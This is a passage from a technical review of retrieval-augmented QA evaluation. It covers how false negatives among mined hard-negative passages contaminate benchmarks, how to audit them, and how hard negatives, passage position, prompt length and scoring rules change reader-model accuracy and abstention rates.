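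The estimated rate of false negatives can vary considerably with the judge. Choi and colleagues had Qwen3 models check the same ten hard negatives per question. The 32-billion-parameter model relabelled an average of 1.6 as positives (16%), and the 8-billion-parameter model relabelled 3.1 (31%).

Kochergin and Konovalov checked whole contexts for false negatives. Their main benchmark, RECOR, has 858 conversational questions in its development set, on subjects such as law, drones and biology, drawn mostly from StackExchange. They retrieved five documents per question with each of four retrievers and selected the contexts without a gold document, which an evaluator might assume lack the answer. The judge model, phi-4, labeled 28% of these contexts as containing the answer for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest.

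Two checks support these figures. When the documents had been retrieved for a different conversation, phi-4 labeled only 4.1% of contexts as containing the answer, so it was not accepting every context. A reader model, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly from 62–67% of the contexts that phi-4 labeled as containing the answer and from 23–30% of the rest. Without documents, Qwen3-4B answered 1% of the same questions correctly.

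In 41% of the mislabelled contexts from the second-strongest retriever, the best evidence was a document mined as a hard negative for the same question.

The same problem appeared, less severely, on MTRAG, a benchmark that has no mined negatives and takes its gold labels from human annotators. The share of "answerless" contexts that contained the answer rose from 23% with the weakest retriever to about 40% with the stronger ones. For one dense retriever, the answer in 56 of the 109 mislabelled contexts came only from passages that the annotators had never seen for that question, so the human labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

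Small audits of more carefully labelled benchmarks report much lower rates. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images together, had people check the documents that its best retriever ranked highest. The false negative rate was 2.5% for one type of task, in a sample of 120 documents, and 3.3% for another.

*Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) comes closest to measuring the rate of false negatives after filtering. It uses AmbigQA, which is built from ambiguous Natural Questions queries, and SituatedQA, whose answers depend on time or place. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 each question with its gold answer and a distractor, and removed the item if GPT-5.5 judged the distractor correct too. This removed 79 of 875 AmbigQA items and 118 of 792 SituatedQA items. One author then checked a sample by hand. Of 53 distractors that had passed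 the filter, one was clearly a correct answer (1.9%). Of 22 that the filter had removed, 8 were correct answers, 9 were valid distractors and 5 were unclear.

That audit covers question sets chosen for their ambiguity, and GPT-5.5 saw no retrieved passages. Its results therefore don't give the rate of false negatives among the top 19 Wikipedia passages left after a string or entailment filter, so a tester who needs that rate has to measure it.

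### From passages to contexts

A small rate per passage can spoil many contexts. If each distractor has a probability p of being a false negative, a context with k distractors contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each distractor has an independent 1% chance of being a false negative, the chance that a prompt with 19 distractors contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^19, or 17%. With a 0.2% chance for each distractor and 900 distractors, roughly what a 128K-token prompt holds, it is 83.5%.

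| False negatives among distractors | 9 distractors | 19 distractors | 900 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 83.5% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 17.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 24.0% | 43.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that p is the same for every passage and that false negatives occur independently, but neither assumption is exactly true. Passages that contain the answer tend to rank high, so p should be lower for lower-ranked passages, and a rate measured in the top ten would overstate the share of false negatives in a 900-passage context.

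False negatives also cluster by question. A vague question or one with a missing alias may have many, while most questions have none. The data of Thakur and colleagues show some clustering. Among questions with at least one false negative, 58% had one, 19% had two, and 23% had three or more. About nine in ten of these questions came from MS MARCO. If its false negatives were spread independently over 25 passages per question, only about 14% would have three or more. At the same average rate, clustering contaminates fewer contexts than the formula predicts, but those contexts contain more false negatives.

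### Why the hardest passages are the least reliable

Choosing the hardest distractors raises the share of false negatives, because a passage that answers the question ranks high and has a distracting effect close to 1.

Suppose 3% of the candidates are false negatives, and the selection step keeps 90% of those but only 30% of the valid hard negatives. Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 are false negatives and 970 are valid. The selection keeps 27 false negatives and 291 valid ones, so the false share is

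27 / (27 + 291) = 8.5%

If selection keeps a fraction *a* of the false negatives and a fraction *b* of the valid negatives, it multiplies the odds of drawing a false negative by *a*/*b*, which is 3 here. Another selection step with the same ratio would raise the share of false negatives from 8.5% to about 22%. Even at 8.5%, if false negatives occurred independently, 82% of contexts with 19 distractors would contain at least one.

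Kochergin and Konovalov's results fit this pattern, since the share of mislabelled contexts rose with each stronger retriever. Because lenient judge models might credit any document on the right topic, Kochergin and Konovalov also counted contexts with a near-verbatim copy of a gold document, which requires no judgement. The share was 1.6% with the weakest retriever, 6.0% with the next, 16.4% with the third and 9.5% with the strongest. The trend isn't perfectly regular, but the three stronger retrievers all found copies far more often than the weakest.

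The same bias affects comparisons between retrievers. If a reader's answers are marked wrong more often with passages from the better retriever, some of those answers may be correct and come from passages mislabeled as negatives.

### Does a known answer solve the problem?

Amiraz and colleagues argue that false negatives are "less of a problem" for testers than for people who train retrievers, because testers have the reference answer and can filter more accurately. *RocketQA* supports this to some extent, describing filtering as not challenging for factoid questions, whose answers are short. We can therefore infer little from the 70% figure about a test built on Natural Questions with an answer filter.

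The argument is sound as a comparison, but it doesn't show that few enough errors remain, because the filter starts with many passages that answer the question. Suppose a quarter of the candidates do, roughly the rate at which Contriever's top passage contained an accepted answer. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly discards 10% of the others leaves a list in which 1.8% of passages are false negatives. With 19 distractors per context, 29% of contexts would then contain at least one false negative. If the filter caught 99%, about 7% of contexts still would. A quarter is probably too high for passages further down the list, so both figures are probably overestimates.

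A reference answer also doesn't help with questions that have several valid answers. Catching the Ravens passage requires either a list of all valid answers with their dates or a judge that is allowed to reject the question.

Knowing the answer probably makes tests with ten or twenty passages usable if someone checks the result. It offers much less protection for tests that use hundreds of passages or keep only the most distracting ones.

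### What a false negative does to the score

The effect depends on what the false negative contains and on whether the gold passage is in the prompt.

A second copy of the annotated answer makes the task easier, so the hard negatives seem less harmful than they are.

A passage with a different valid answer lowers the score instead. A reader that answers "Baltimore Ravens" has used its passages sensibly, but the scorer marks it wrong, so the hard negatives seem more harmful than they are.

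The two errors can cancel out in the average. The figures below are invented and assume a test with the gold passage in every prompt. "Marked correct" is the share of replies that match the annotated answer, and "actually correct" also counts replies that give another valid answer.

| Context | Share of contexts | Marked correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false negative | 83% | 60% | 60% |
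| Annotated answer repeated | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Another valid answer present | 7% | 30% | 80% |
| All contexts | 100% | 59.9% | 63.4% |

The reported score of 59.9% is almost the same as the 60% that clean contexts would give, although 17% of the contexts are faulty, so the average alone would not reveal the problem. The errors might not cancel for another reader, such as one that tends to choose the first plausible answer and so picks the rival answer more often.

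When the gold passage is absent, a correct answer found in either kind of false negative is scored as a failure to abstain, so the test penalises the readers that are best at finding answers. If 17.4% of contexts contain a false negative, a reader that always responded correctly would score only 82.6%, while one that always abstained without reading anything would score 100%.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested how much this matters on 258 comparisons that a study of abstention might report, such as whether one model refuses more often than another. They first counted a context as unanswerable if it had no gold document, and then if phi-4 judged that its documents didn't contain the answer. Switching from the first definition to the second changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 comparisons, 13 of which reversed direction. Replacing phi-4 with another judge model changed only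 25, and none reversed. The labels based on gold documents also made the retriever's score look like the best way to detect missing answers, although the retriever computes that score without checking the documents for an answer.

Random passages almost never contain the answer, so false negatives affect the hard-negative condition but barely affect the random control. If a test reports the difference between the two conditions, that difference includes nearly all of the error.

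### The rerun on unambiguous questions

In a footnote to *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of distractors may contain a reasonable answer because of ambiguity in Natural Questions. To check whether this affected their findings, they repeated the experiment on questions that existing annotations mark as unambiguous. The results were similar, with accuracy again highest when the gold passage came first or last.

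This is partly because each question appears with the same distractors at every gold position, so a false negative is present in all the prompts being compared. It can change the curve's height more easily than its shape. It could still change the shape somewhat, since the extra copy of the answer would help most when the gold passage is in the middle, where readers tend to overlook it.

The rerun is good evidence for the paper's claim about position, but weaker evidence for the accuracy figures. Choosing unambiguous questions removes those with several valid answers, but leaves unmarked copies and missing aliases in place. It also doesn't give a false negative rate, which anyone using the same files to measure how many points hard negatives take off the score would need.

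### How to audit a test

An audit estimates the false negative rate that remains in the test after all filtering and selection. People read a sample of the passages, and the estimate needs an interval to show how uncertain it is.

1. Write down what counts as answering the question. The rule should cover partial answers, other valid answers and facts that were true only on the date of the dump.
2. Divide the distractors by rank and sample from each group, taking a larger share from the top ranks, where false negatives are more likely.
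3. Have two people judge each question-passage pair independently, without seeing its rank or label, and settle disagreements afterwards. Mixing in some gold passages and some random ones shows whether the judges are too strict or too lenient.
4. Weight each group's rate by its share of the test, and calculate a confidence interval.

Consider a test with 2,655 questions and 19 distractors each, or 50,445 pairs. The counts of false negatives are invented.

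| Ranks | Pairs in the test | Pairs read | False negatives found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7,965 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
| 4–9 | 15,930 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 10–19 | 26,550 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The overall rate is (3 × 4.0 + 6 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5) / 19, or 1.4%. The simple average of all 700 pairs is 2.3%, which is too high because the sample over-represents the top ranks. The approximate 95% interval is 0.5% to 2.2%. At those rates, between 10% and 34% of contexts would be contaminated if the errors were independent. Reading 700 pairs at 30 seconds each takes one person about six hours.

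Passages from the same question are not independent observations. Kochergin and Konovalov handle this by resampling whole conversation turns, each with all its documents, 1,000 times and taking the range that covers 95% of the results. A tester can resample whole questions in the same way.

The tester can also read every distractor for a random sample of questions. A hundred questions with 19 distractors each make 1,900 pairs, which would take each annotator about 16 hours. This measures the share of contaminated contexts directly, without assuming that false negatives occur independently. If 20 of the 100 contexts contained a false negative, the 95% interval would be about 13% to 29%. The tester can then compare the reader model's score on the clean contexts with its score on all 100 to see whether the contamination made a visible difference.

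The intervals matter because most published audits are small. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* reports one false negative among 53 items, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.1%. If those were per-passage rates in a test with 19 distractors per context, between 1% and 87% of contexts could contain at least one false negative. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 pairs.

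Language models can reduce how much people have to read. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using judges from more than one model family and first testing each on passages that can't contain the answer. In their control, the small model SmolLM3-3B marked 30.7% of contexts taken from other conversations as containing the answer. They conclude that small open models are good enough to show a trend but too lenient to give absolute rates. Large models also make the opposite mistake. For example, phi-4 judged 59 of 858 gold contexts insufficient. Where possible, people should check a sample of the passages that the model accepted as valid distractors, as well as those it flagged, because only the accepted ones stay in the test.

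Very long contexts are the hardest to audit. If a reader checks 1,500 randomly chosen pairs and finds no false negatives, the rate could still be as high as 0.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, with 900 distractors per prompt, more than 80% of the contexts would contain at least one false negative.

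## How much do hard negatives lower accuracy when the answer is also present?

When a prompt already contains the gold passage, adding hard negatives lowers a reader's accuracy by almost 0 to about 40 percentage points. The largest losses occur with small models from 2023 and with very long prompts. Recent models given a few hard negatives mostly lose less than 10 points. Adding passages lengthens the prompt and pushes the gold passage away from the question, so the misleading content of hard negatives causes only part of these losses.

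### The first controlled results

*The Power of Noise* gradually added passages to a prompt that contained the gold passage. With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of 10,000 questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy when the added passages came before the gold passage, which stayed next to the question.

| Added passages | Hard negatives | Random passages | Difference (points) |
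|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% | 14.3 |
| 8 | 37.5% | 56.1% | 18.6 |
| 12 | 39.9% | 58.4% | 18.5 |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% | 18.1 |

Adding one hard negative lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, and adding 17 more lowered it by only about 5 more. Adding one random passage instead lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points, so more than half of the initial drop came from adding any second passage. With more random passages, accuracy recovered and slightly passed its starting point, while with more hard negatives it stayed low. From eight passages on, accuracy was about 18 points lower with hard negatives than with random passages at equal length, which is the best estimate of the hard negatives' effect on this model.

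Random passages lowered accuracy unless the gold passage was next to the question. With 18 random passages, accuracy was 34.7% when the gold passage came first and 29.8% when it was in the middle, 22 and 27 points below the score with the gold passage alone. Replacing the random passages with hard negatives lowered accuracy by another 11 to 12 points, to 23.5% and 18.0% respectively.

The three other models also did worse with hard negatives than with random passages. With eight passages added before the gold one, Falcon 7B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 24.2% with hard negatives and to 37.0% with random passages. Phi-2's fell from 44.4% to 34.2% with hard negatives and to 42.6% with random passages. MPT 7B's fell from 21.5% to 19.4% with hard negatives but rose to 29.1% with random passages.

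Liu and colleagues tested larger models, placing the gold passage at different positions among 10, 20 or 30 passages. Accuracy was usually highest with the gold passage at the start or end. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap between the best and worst positions could exceed 20 points. The model answered 88.3% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 56.1% with no passages. With the gold passage in the worst position among 20 or 30 passages, it scored below 56.1%, a loss of more than 32 points compared with the gold passage alone.

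Liu and colleagues also replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages. Every model scored higher, but accuracy still depended on where the gold passage was in the prompt. Similar distractors therefore explain only part of the loss, since the models also struggled to use the gold passage when the distractors were random.

Questions that need several passages show a similar loss. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave an older model, Flan-T5-XL, all the passages that a MuSiQue question required and then added distractors. One distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that needed two passages, and by about 14% on those that needed three or four. The loss may be larger on two-passage questions because one distractor makes up a larger share of a shorter prompt. They did not test random passages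 as a control, so these figures include the effect of extra text.

### Do random passages help?

The abstract of *The Power of Noise* reports that adding random documents improves accuracy by up to 35%. This is a relative gain, and it matches a test in which the prompt was not guaranteed to contain the gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly from four passages retrieved by Contriever, and 25.3% with 15 random passages added, a gain of 6.6 points. When the gold passage was in the prompt next to the question, Llama 2 gained at most 2.2 points, MPT gained up to 7.8 points, and Falcon lost accuracy at every number of random passages tested.

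Cuconasu and colleagues then replaced the random Wikipedia passages with Reddit posts, and later with sentences made of random words. With four retrieved passages and 15 of these additions, accuracy was 27.9% with Reddit posts and 26.3% with random words. The benefit therefore can't have come from information in the added text.

Cuconasu and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the weights a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Earlier research had linked very concentrated (low-entropy) attention to degenerate output. Cuconasu and colleagues found that attention entropy was about three times as high with random passages as with the gold passage alone. They suggested that the random text might prevent this failure, but they call the question open. A longer prompt also gives the model more tokens to spread its attention over, so entropy could rise without improving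 the answers.

The low starting scores suggest a different explanation. MPT answered only 21.5% of questions correctly when its prompt held a single passage containing the answer. Finding the answer can't have been very hard, so the model probably had trouble with the format of the task.

*The Powerless Noise*, the 2026 reproduction, identifies several possible causes of such trouble:

- The researchers compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter, which can distort attention.
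- They sent the prompt as raw text, without the formatting that chat models learn to expect.
- The five-token instruction, with its NO-RES option, could encourage refusals.
- The 15-token limit cut off some answers.

The reproduction repeated the original experiments with Llama 2 and MPT and found the same pattern. It then compared 4-bit with full-precision models, tried four newer ones (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), added the chat format, raised the output limit to 100 tokens and rewrote the instruction. With less restrictive prompts and limits, scores with the gold passage alone rose, and the benefit of random passages became much smaller for Llama 3 and vanished for several of the other newer models. Small changes in prompt wording or output length could make the benefit appear or disappear.

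These results weaken the attention explanation. The output limit takes effect only after the model has started to answer, so it can't change how the model reads the passages. Any part of the benefit that depended on that limit must come from something other than attention.

Random passages can also raise accuracy with a different prompt. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) used another instruction and measured whether the answer label appeared in the response. On Natural Questions, Mixtral 8x7B scored higher with random passages than with the gold passage alone, and so did TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) when the prompt had five passages. Llama 2 7B and Solar 10.7B did not show this gain.

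Later papers from the original research group make a weaker claim. Cuconasu and colleagues, in their study of positional bias, and Trappolini and colleagues both summarise the 2024 result as showing that random passages do not affect answer quality. That fairly describes a typical modern reader with a suitable prompt. If a test shows a large benefit from random passages, it is worth first checking for refusals and cut-off answers in the short prompts.

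*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text changed a model's answers to single questions, using random characters, random tokens, random webpages and earlier turns in which the model answered unrelated questions. The earlier turns caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. There was some overlap in which questions each kind of text affected, with mean correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and 0.24 on SimpleQA (short factual questions). Average accuracy may barely move if random passages turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A tester should therefore count changes in both directions and compare them with the changes between two runs of the same prompt.

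### Results for newer models

In the most direct recent comparison, *MUDDLE*, Luo and colleagues combined one long source document with either hard negatives or random documents. The table gives the share of 270 questions that a judge model marked correct.

| Model | Source alone | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
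| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Four hard negatives lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for gpt-5-mini and 6.2 points for grok-4.3, both statistically significant drops. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy barely changed. Comparing hard with random documents separates the effect of resemblance from that of length, and there only gpt-5-mini showed a clear difference, of 3 to 4 points (p = 0.016 with both context sizes pooled). Luo and colleagues ran each condition once and describe the effect as directional.

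These losses are small for prompts of this size. With four hard negatives, the median prompt held about 383,000 characters, while 18 Wikipedia passages hold around 11,000. But the tests used different questions, distractors and scoring, so the decrease in accuracy loss from 18 points in 2024 to 3 or 4 in 2026 can't be attributed to better models alone.

Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable. In HaystackCraft, Li and colleagues filled the prompt with retrieved Wikipedia articles and tested twelve models in the main experiment. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With the dense retriever, filling the prompt to 128K tokens lowered F1 by an average of 9.8 points for the reasoning models and 23.3 points for the other seven. Llama-3.1-70B lost 41.9 points, while Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that is much smaller, lost 12.4.

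Model size alone is a less reliable predictor of how much accuracy a model loses to hard negatives. When Trappolini and colleagues replaced weak distractors with hard ones, Llama 70B lost slightly more accuracy than Llama 3B, but in a similar test by Amiraz and colleagues, the larger Llama lost less. Reasoning models may do better because they can check a passage against the question before answering, but they also tend to be newer, and HaystackCraft's results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of being newer.

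Training with distracting context can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a related test in which none of the documents contained the answer, so the model had to rely on memory. Adding the documents lowered its score by 30–40%. After training on question-answer examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%.

Hard negatives lower accuracy less in newer models, especially reasoning models, but they still lower it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 100 HaystackCraft questions, lost 6.6 and 7.3 points at 128K tokens with the dense retriever. *MUDDLE* includes newer models, but not the strongest ones available in late 2026. Luo and colleagues left out claude-sonnet-4.6 because of its cost.

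### When the model searches again

A search agent can rewrite its question after each search, so a mistake in one round can bring worse passages into the next. Li and colleagues simulated this with eight models on 100 HaystackCraft questions. In each round, the model received the needed articles and the distractors for its current question. It then wrote a summary and a refined question, which determined the distractors in the next round. The researchers either forced two or three rounds or let the model choose when to stop, with a maximum of three.

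The table gives F1 scores for the three strongest models with the dense retriever. "None" means that the prompt held only the needed articles.

| Model | Distractors | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Model decides (up to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 78.3 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 | Up to 128K tokens | 71.7 | 66.3 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 75.9 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
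| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 128K tokens | 68.5 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 79.9 | 60.2 | 39.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Up to 128K tokens | 70.1 | 53.3 | 37.9 | 65.6 |

Much of the accuracy lost over several rounds has a source other than distraction. Li and colleagues conclude that even advanced models distract themselves over several rounds, but GPT-5 mini fell from 79.9 to 39.6 when the researchers forced three rounds with only the needed articles in the prompt. In one case, GPT-5 mini rewrote a question about which country a band member was a citizen of as a yes-or-no question about the United States and finally answered "Yes". It turned another open question into a multiple-choice one and answered "A".

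The difference between each model's two rows is the accuracy lost to distractors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this loss grew from 7.3 points in one round to 15.8 in three. For GPT-5, it stayed at about 6 points, although with BM25 and PageRank it grew from 3.1 to 8.4. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

One error by Gemma-3-12B shows how the harm can build up. Asked what body of water is near the place where John Dury died, the model misread an article and mistook his birthplace, Edinburgh, for his place of death. It put Edinburgh into the refined question, which moves articles about Edinburgh up the ranking, and then answered with the Firth of Forth.

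Letting the model stop early recovered most of the loss for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but none of the eight models reliably beat its own single-round score.

### Position

The position of the gold passage can change a score as much as the distractors do, and the best position differs between studies. For Llama 2 7B, both *The Power of Noise* and *Lost in the Middle* found higher accuracy with the gold passage near the end. Hutter and colleagues found that, with five passages from Natural Questions, the model did worse when the gold passage came last, and on HotpotQA it did best with the gold passage in the middle. The studies used different prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

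Hutter and colleagues also found that the type of distractor affects how much the gold passage's position matters. Moving the gold passage from first to last among hard negatives lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45%, compared with 1.16% among random passages. For Mixtral, the same move raised the score by 6.81% among hard negatives and 1.95% among random ones. Controlling for position therefore means running every question with the gold passage in several positions, for both hard and random distractors, and comparing the averages.

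A real system can't choose the gold passage's position, because it doesn't know which passage answers the question. Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether position still matters in such systems. They first ran a controlled test with one relevant passage among four weak distractors, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on the relevant passage's position. Putting one hard distractor among the weak ones lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by more when the hard distractor came last.

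They then gave the models the top five passages from real searches in five orders: the retriever's order, its reverse, a random shuffle, an order that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model used best, and one that kept them out of the positions where distractors did the most harm. With a dense retriever and a reranker, Qwen scored between 68.5% and 71.7% depending on the order, and Llama 3.3 70B between 74.3% and 75.5%. With BM25, Qwen's five scores were within 0.3 points of each other. No order was significantly better than random shuffling for any model or retriever.

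Their explanation is that search ranks both relevant passages and strong distractors near the top. Moving the top results into a favourable position helps the model use the answer, but it also makes the distractors more harmful. This fits their finding that better search also retrieves more distracting passages.

The result applies to short prompts. With five passages, position made a difference of at most 5 points for any model, even in the controlled test, compared with more than 20 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 or 30 passages. Iratni and colleagues, also using five passages, found exact-match scores of 54.5% with the relevant passages at the beginning, 53.9% in the middle and 55.7% at the end. Order can still matter a great deal in very long prompts, as it did for Gemma-3-27B in HaystackCraft, although that benchmark guarantees that the needed articles are present, which a real search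 doesn't.

### Length

*The Power of Noise* and *MUDDLE* both control for prompt length by comparing hard negatives with random passages in equally long prompts. This makes their results more informative than a drop from the score with only the gold passage.

*MUDDLE* matches hard negatives to random documents by page count, so their lengths are only approximately equal. With two documents, the median prompt with hard negatives had 11% more characters than the median prompt with random documents, and with four it had 6% more. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of topic from that of length. A few of the random documents may also be on a related topic by chance, which would make the measured effect too small.

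HaystackCraft has no control with random passages, so its accuracy losses at 128K tokens are upper limits on the harm caused by hard negatives' resemblance to relevant passages. Some of the loss may come from prompt length alone. The same is true of any drop in accuracy between *HELMET*'s shortest and longest prompts.

### What the model already knows

Hard negatives can appear less harmful when a model already knows some of the answers. If it knows half of them and never changes those, and hard negatives lower its accuracy on the other half by 10 points, the measured loss is only 5 points. Yeh and Li found, however, that a distracting passage can override some of the answers a model already knows.

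Li and colleagues tested how well models could answer the HaystackCraft questions from memory by asking them without any articles. Every model scored above zero, and all scored substantially higher when given the needed articles. Scores were generally lower on questions that required more articles, so those questions depended less on memory. Li and colleagues also argue that their April 2025 copy of Wikipedia is newer than most models' training data, and that scores fell in longer prompts because the models were reading the text instead of recalling answers. Neither argument rules out memory, because the questions come from older datasets and many of the answers were in earlier copies of Wikipedia. Scores could also fall in longer prompts if the models used the passages only for answers they didn't know.

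A better control is to run each question several times without passages, split the questions by whether the model gets them right, and report how much hard negatives lower accuracy for each group. The result for the questions it gets wrong is the best estimate of the effect with documents the model never saw in training.

### Instructions to extract or abstain

When the instruction lets a model say that the passages don't contain the answer, a hard negative can cause two errors. The model may repeat a wrong answer from the distractor, or it may miss the gold passage and abstain. *The Power of Noise* scores both as wrong, and so does *MUDDLE*, whose prompt allows the reply "Not answerable". Accuracy alone therefore can't show which error the distractors caused. The distinction matters because a false answer is usually worse for the user than no answer.

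The control is to count abstentions separately and repeat the test without the option to abstain. One of the rewritten prompts in *The Powerless Noise* drops both the NO-RES option and the five-token limit, but still tells the model to extract the answer from the documents. HaystackCraft's single-round prompt doesn't offer abstention either, but in the multi-round test Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the articles gave no official nickname for North Carolina, although they contained "Old North State".

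An instruction to extract the answer from the passages also discourages the model from using its memory. The test therefore measures reading more cleanly, but the accuracy loss may differ in a system whose prompt lets the model use its memory.

### Scoring

The substring rule that several of these tests use can reject a correct answer that is worded differently and accept a wrong one. For example, a model that answers "either Petaling Jaya or Kuala Lumpur" gets full credit for the question about the Petronas Towers. Hard negatives supply wrong candidates like Petaling Jaya, so a model that lists several candidates may appear more robust than one that commits to a single answer.

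Limiting responses to 15 tokens leaves the model less room to list several answers but cuts off some correct ones. Raising the limit to 100 tokens fixes the cut-offs but gives the model more room to mention the right string by chance. Some of the improvement that *The Powerless Noise* found in gold-only scores may come from these chance matches, because the paper kept the same scoring rule.

Word-overlap scores have the opposite problem and can be too low for long responses that are correct. In *MUDDLE*, grok-4.3's answers averaged 254 characters, compared with 34 for gpt-5-mini. With the source document alone, the judge model marked 74.4% of grok's answers correct, but grok's average F1 was 39.5. F1 also affects HaystackCraft's multi-round scores. GPT-5 changed the question "What year saw the formation of the Brazilian republic?" to ask for the date as well, and answered "15 November 1889".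 The reference answer is "1889", so the response gets an F1 of 50 although it contains the right year.

Scoring errors cancel out in a comparison between hard and random passages only if they are equally common in both. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same responses in several ways and having people review a sample of the disagreements. Luo and colleagues report three measures, which don't fully agree. With four added documents, gpt-5-mini scored 4.1 points lower with hard negatives than with random documents when graded by the judge, 0.7 points lower on F1, and 1.1 points higher on exact match. F1 was lower with hard negatives for all three models at both context sizes, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size for gpt-5-mini depends heavily on the judge.

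## What happens when the context holds only hard negatives?

A tester can leave out the gold passage and fill the context with only hard negatives. Real searches often produce such a context. No passage then answers the question, and a reader that relies on its passages should output that the answer is missing. The reader may still produce the correct answer from its training, so its score depends on whether the tester accepts answers that the passages don't support.

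### Two ways to score the same reply

NoMIRACL, a test set built on Wikipedia, includes the question "What is the name of the winner of the Abel Prize of 2022?" The search returned ten passages on the history of this mathematics prize, its rules, its committee and universities with past winners. Two mention Endre Szemerédi, who won in 2012, but none names the 2022 winner, Dennis Sullivan. The table shows scores for three possible replies.

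| Reply | Credit for abstaining | Credit for a correct answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dennis Sullivan", from memory | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Endre Szemerédi", from a passage | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Trappolini and colleagues give credit for abstaining. They count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference and at least one passage in the context contains the necessary information, so "Dennis Sullivan" would be marked wrong here. They argue that in fields such as biomedicine a wrong answer can do more harm than admitting uncertainty, and that answers from memory would hide the retriever's failures.

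In their fine-tuning experiment, Amiraz and colleagues count a correct answer regardless of its source. They prompt the model for "a single concise answer" and don't mention abstaining. But when they measure the distracting effect, the probability that a model answers when it should abstain, they tell the model not to use its own knowledge. A model that abstained on every unanswerable question would get the best possible score for distracting effect and zero on the same questions in the fine-tuning experiment.

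The last column shows a compromise used in *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025), a method for training readers. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. If a reader guesses right with probability p, a guess scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. When only correct answers get credit, guessing helps at any nonzero chance of being right. It never helps under a metric that gives credit for abstaining when the passages lack the answer.

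### NoMIRACL and its human judges

Most tests use an automatic filter to remove passages that answer the question. For NoMIRACL, a test in 18 languages, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) instead hired 31 native speakers to judge the passages, as they describe in *Knowing When You Don't Know*. Each annotator read a Wikipedia snippet of up to 100 words and wrote a question that the snippet prompted but did not directly answer. Three retrievers then searched Wikipedia in the same language: BM25, a multilingual version of DPR, and mColBERT, which stores several vectors per passage. The team rescaled the retrievers' scores to between 0 and 1, averaged them and kept at most ten passages per question. Annotators marked each passage relevant or non-relevant.

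The non-relevant subset holds the 24,825 questions for which the annotators rejected every passage, and the relevant subset holds the 31,232 for which they accepted at least one. Some questions are in the non-relevant subset because Wikipedia does not answer them. For "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?", the search finds the article on calculators, which does not explain the button. Others contain spelling mistakes that caused the search to return the wrong passages.

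The reader sees the question and the passages and replies "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". It never has to give the answer. Two rates follow:

hallucination rate = "yes" replies / ("yes" + "I don't know" replies), on the non-relevant subset

error rate = "I don't know" replies / ("yes" + "I don't know" replies), on the relevant subset

Neither rate means much without the other, as the replies to the English questions show.

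| Model | Claimed an answer when there was none | Missed an answer that was there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.4% | 4.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Orca-2-13B | 87.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Llama-2-70B never missed an answer because it responded yes in nearly every case. Across all 18 languages, Mixtral had the lowest hallucination rate, 17.4%, but its error rate was above 40%. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two rates, with a hallucination rate of 35.5%. These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

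The formulas also leave out replies that fit neither category. On the English non-relevant subset, Llama-2-13B repeated the question or instruction 64.8% of the time, answered yes 34.8% of the time and never output "I don't know". If the repetitions are excluded as invalid, its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it answered yes to only about a third of the questions.

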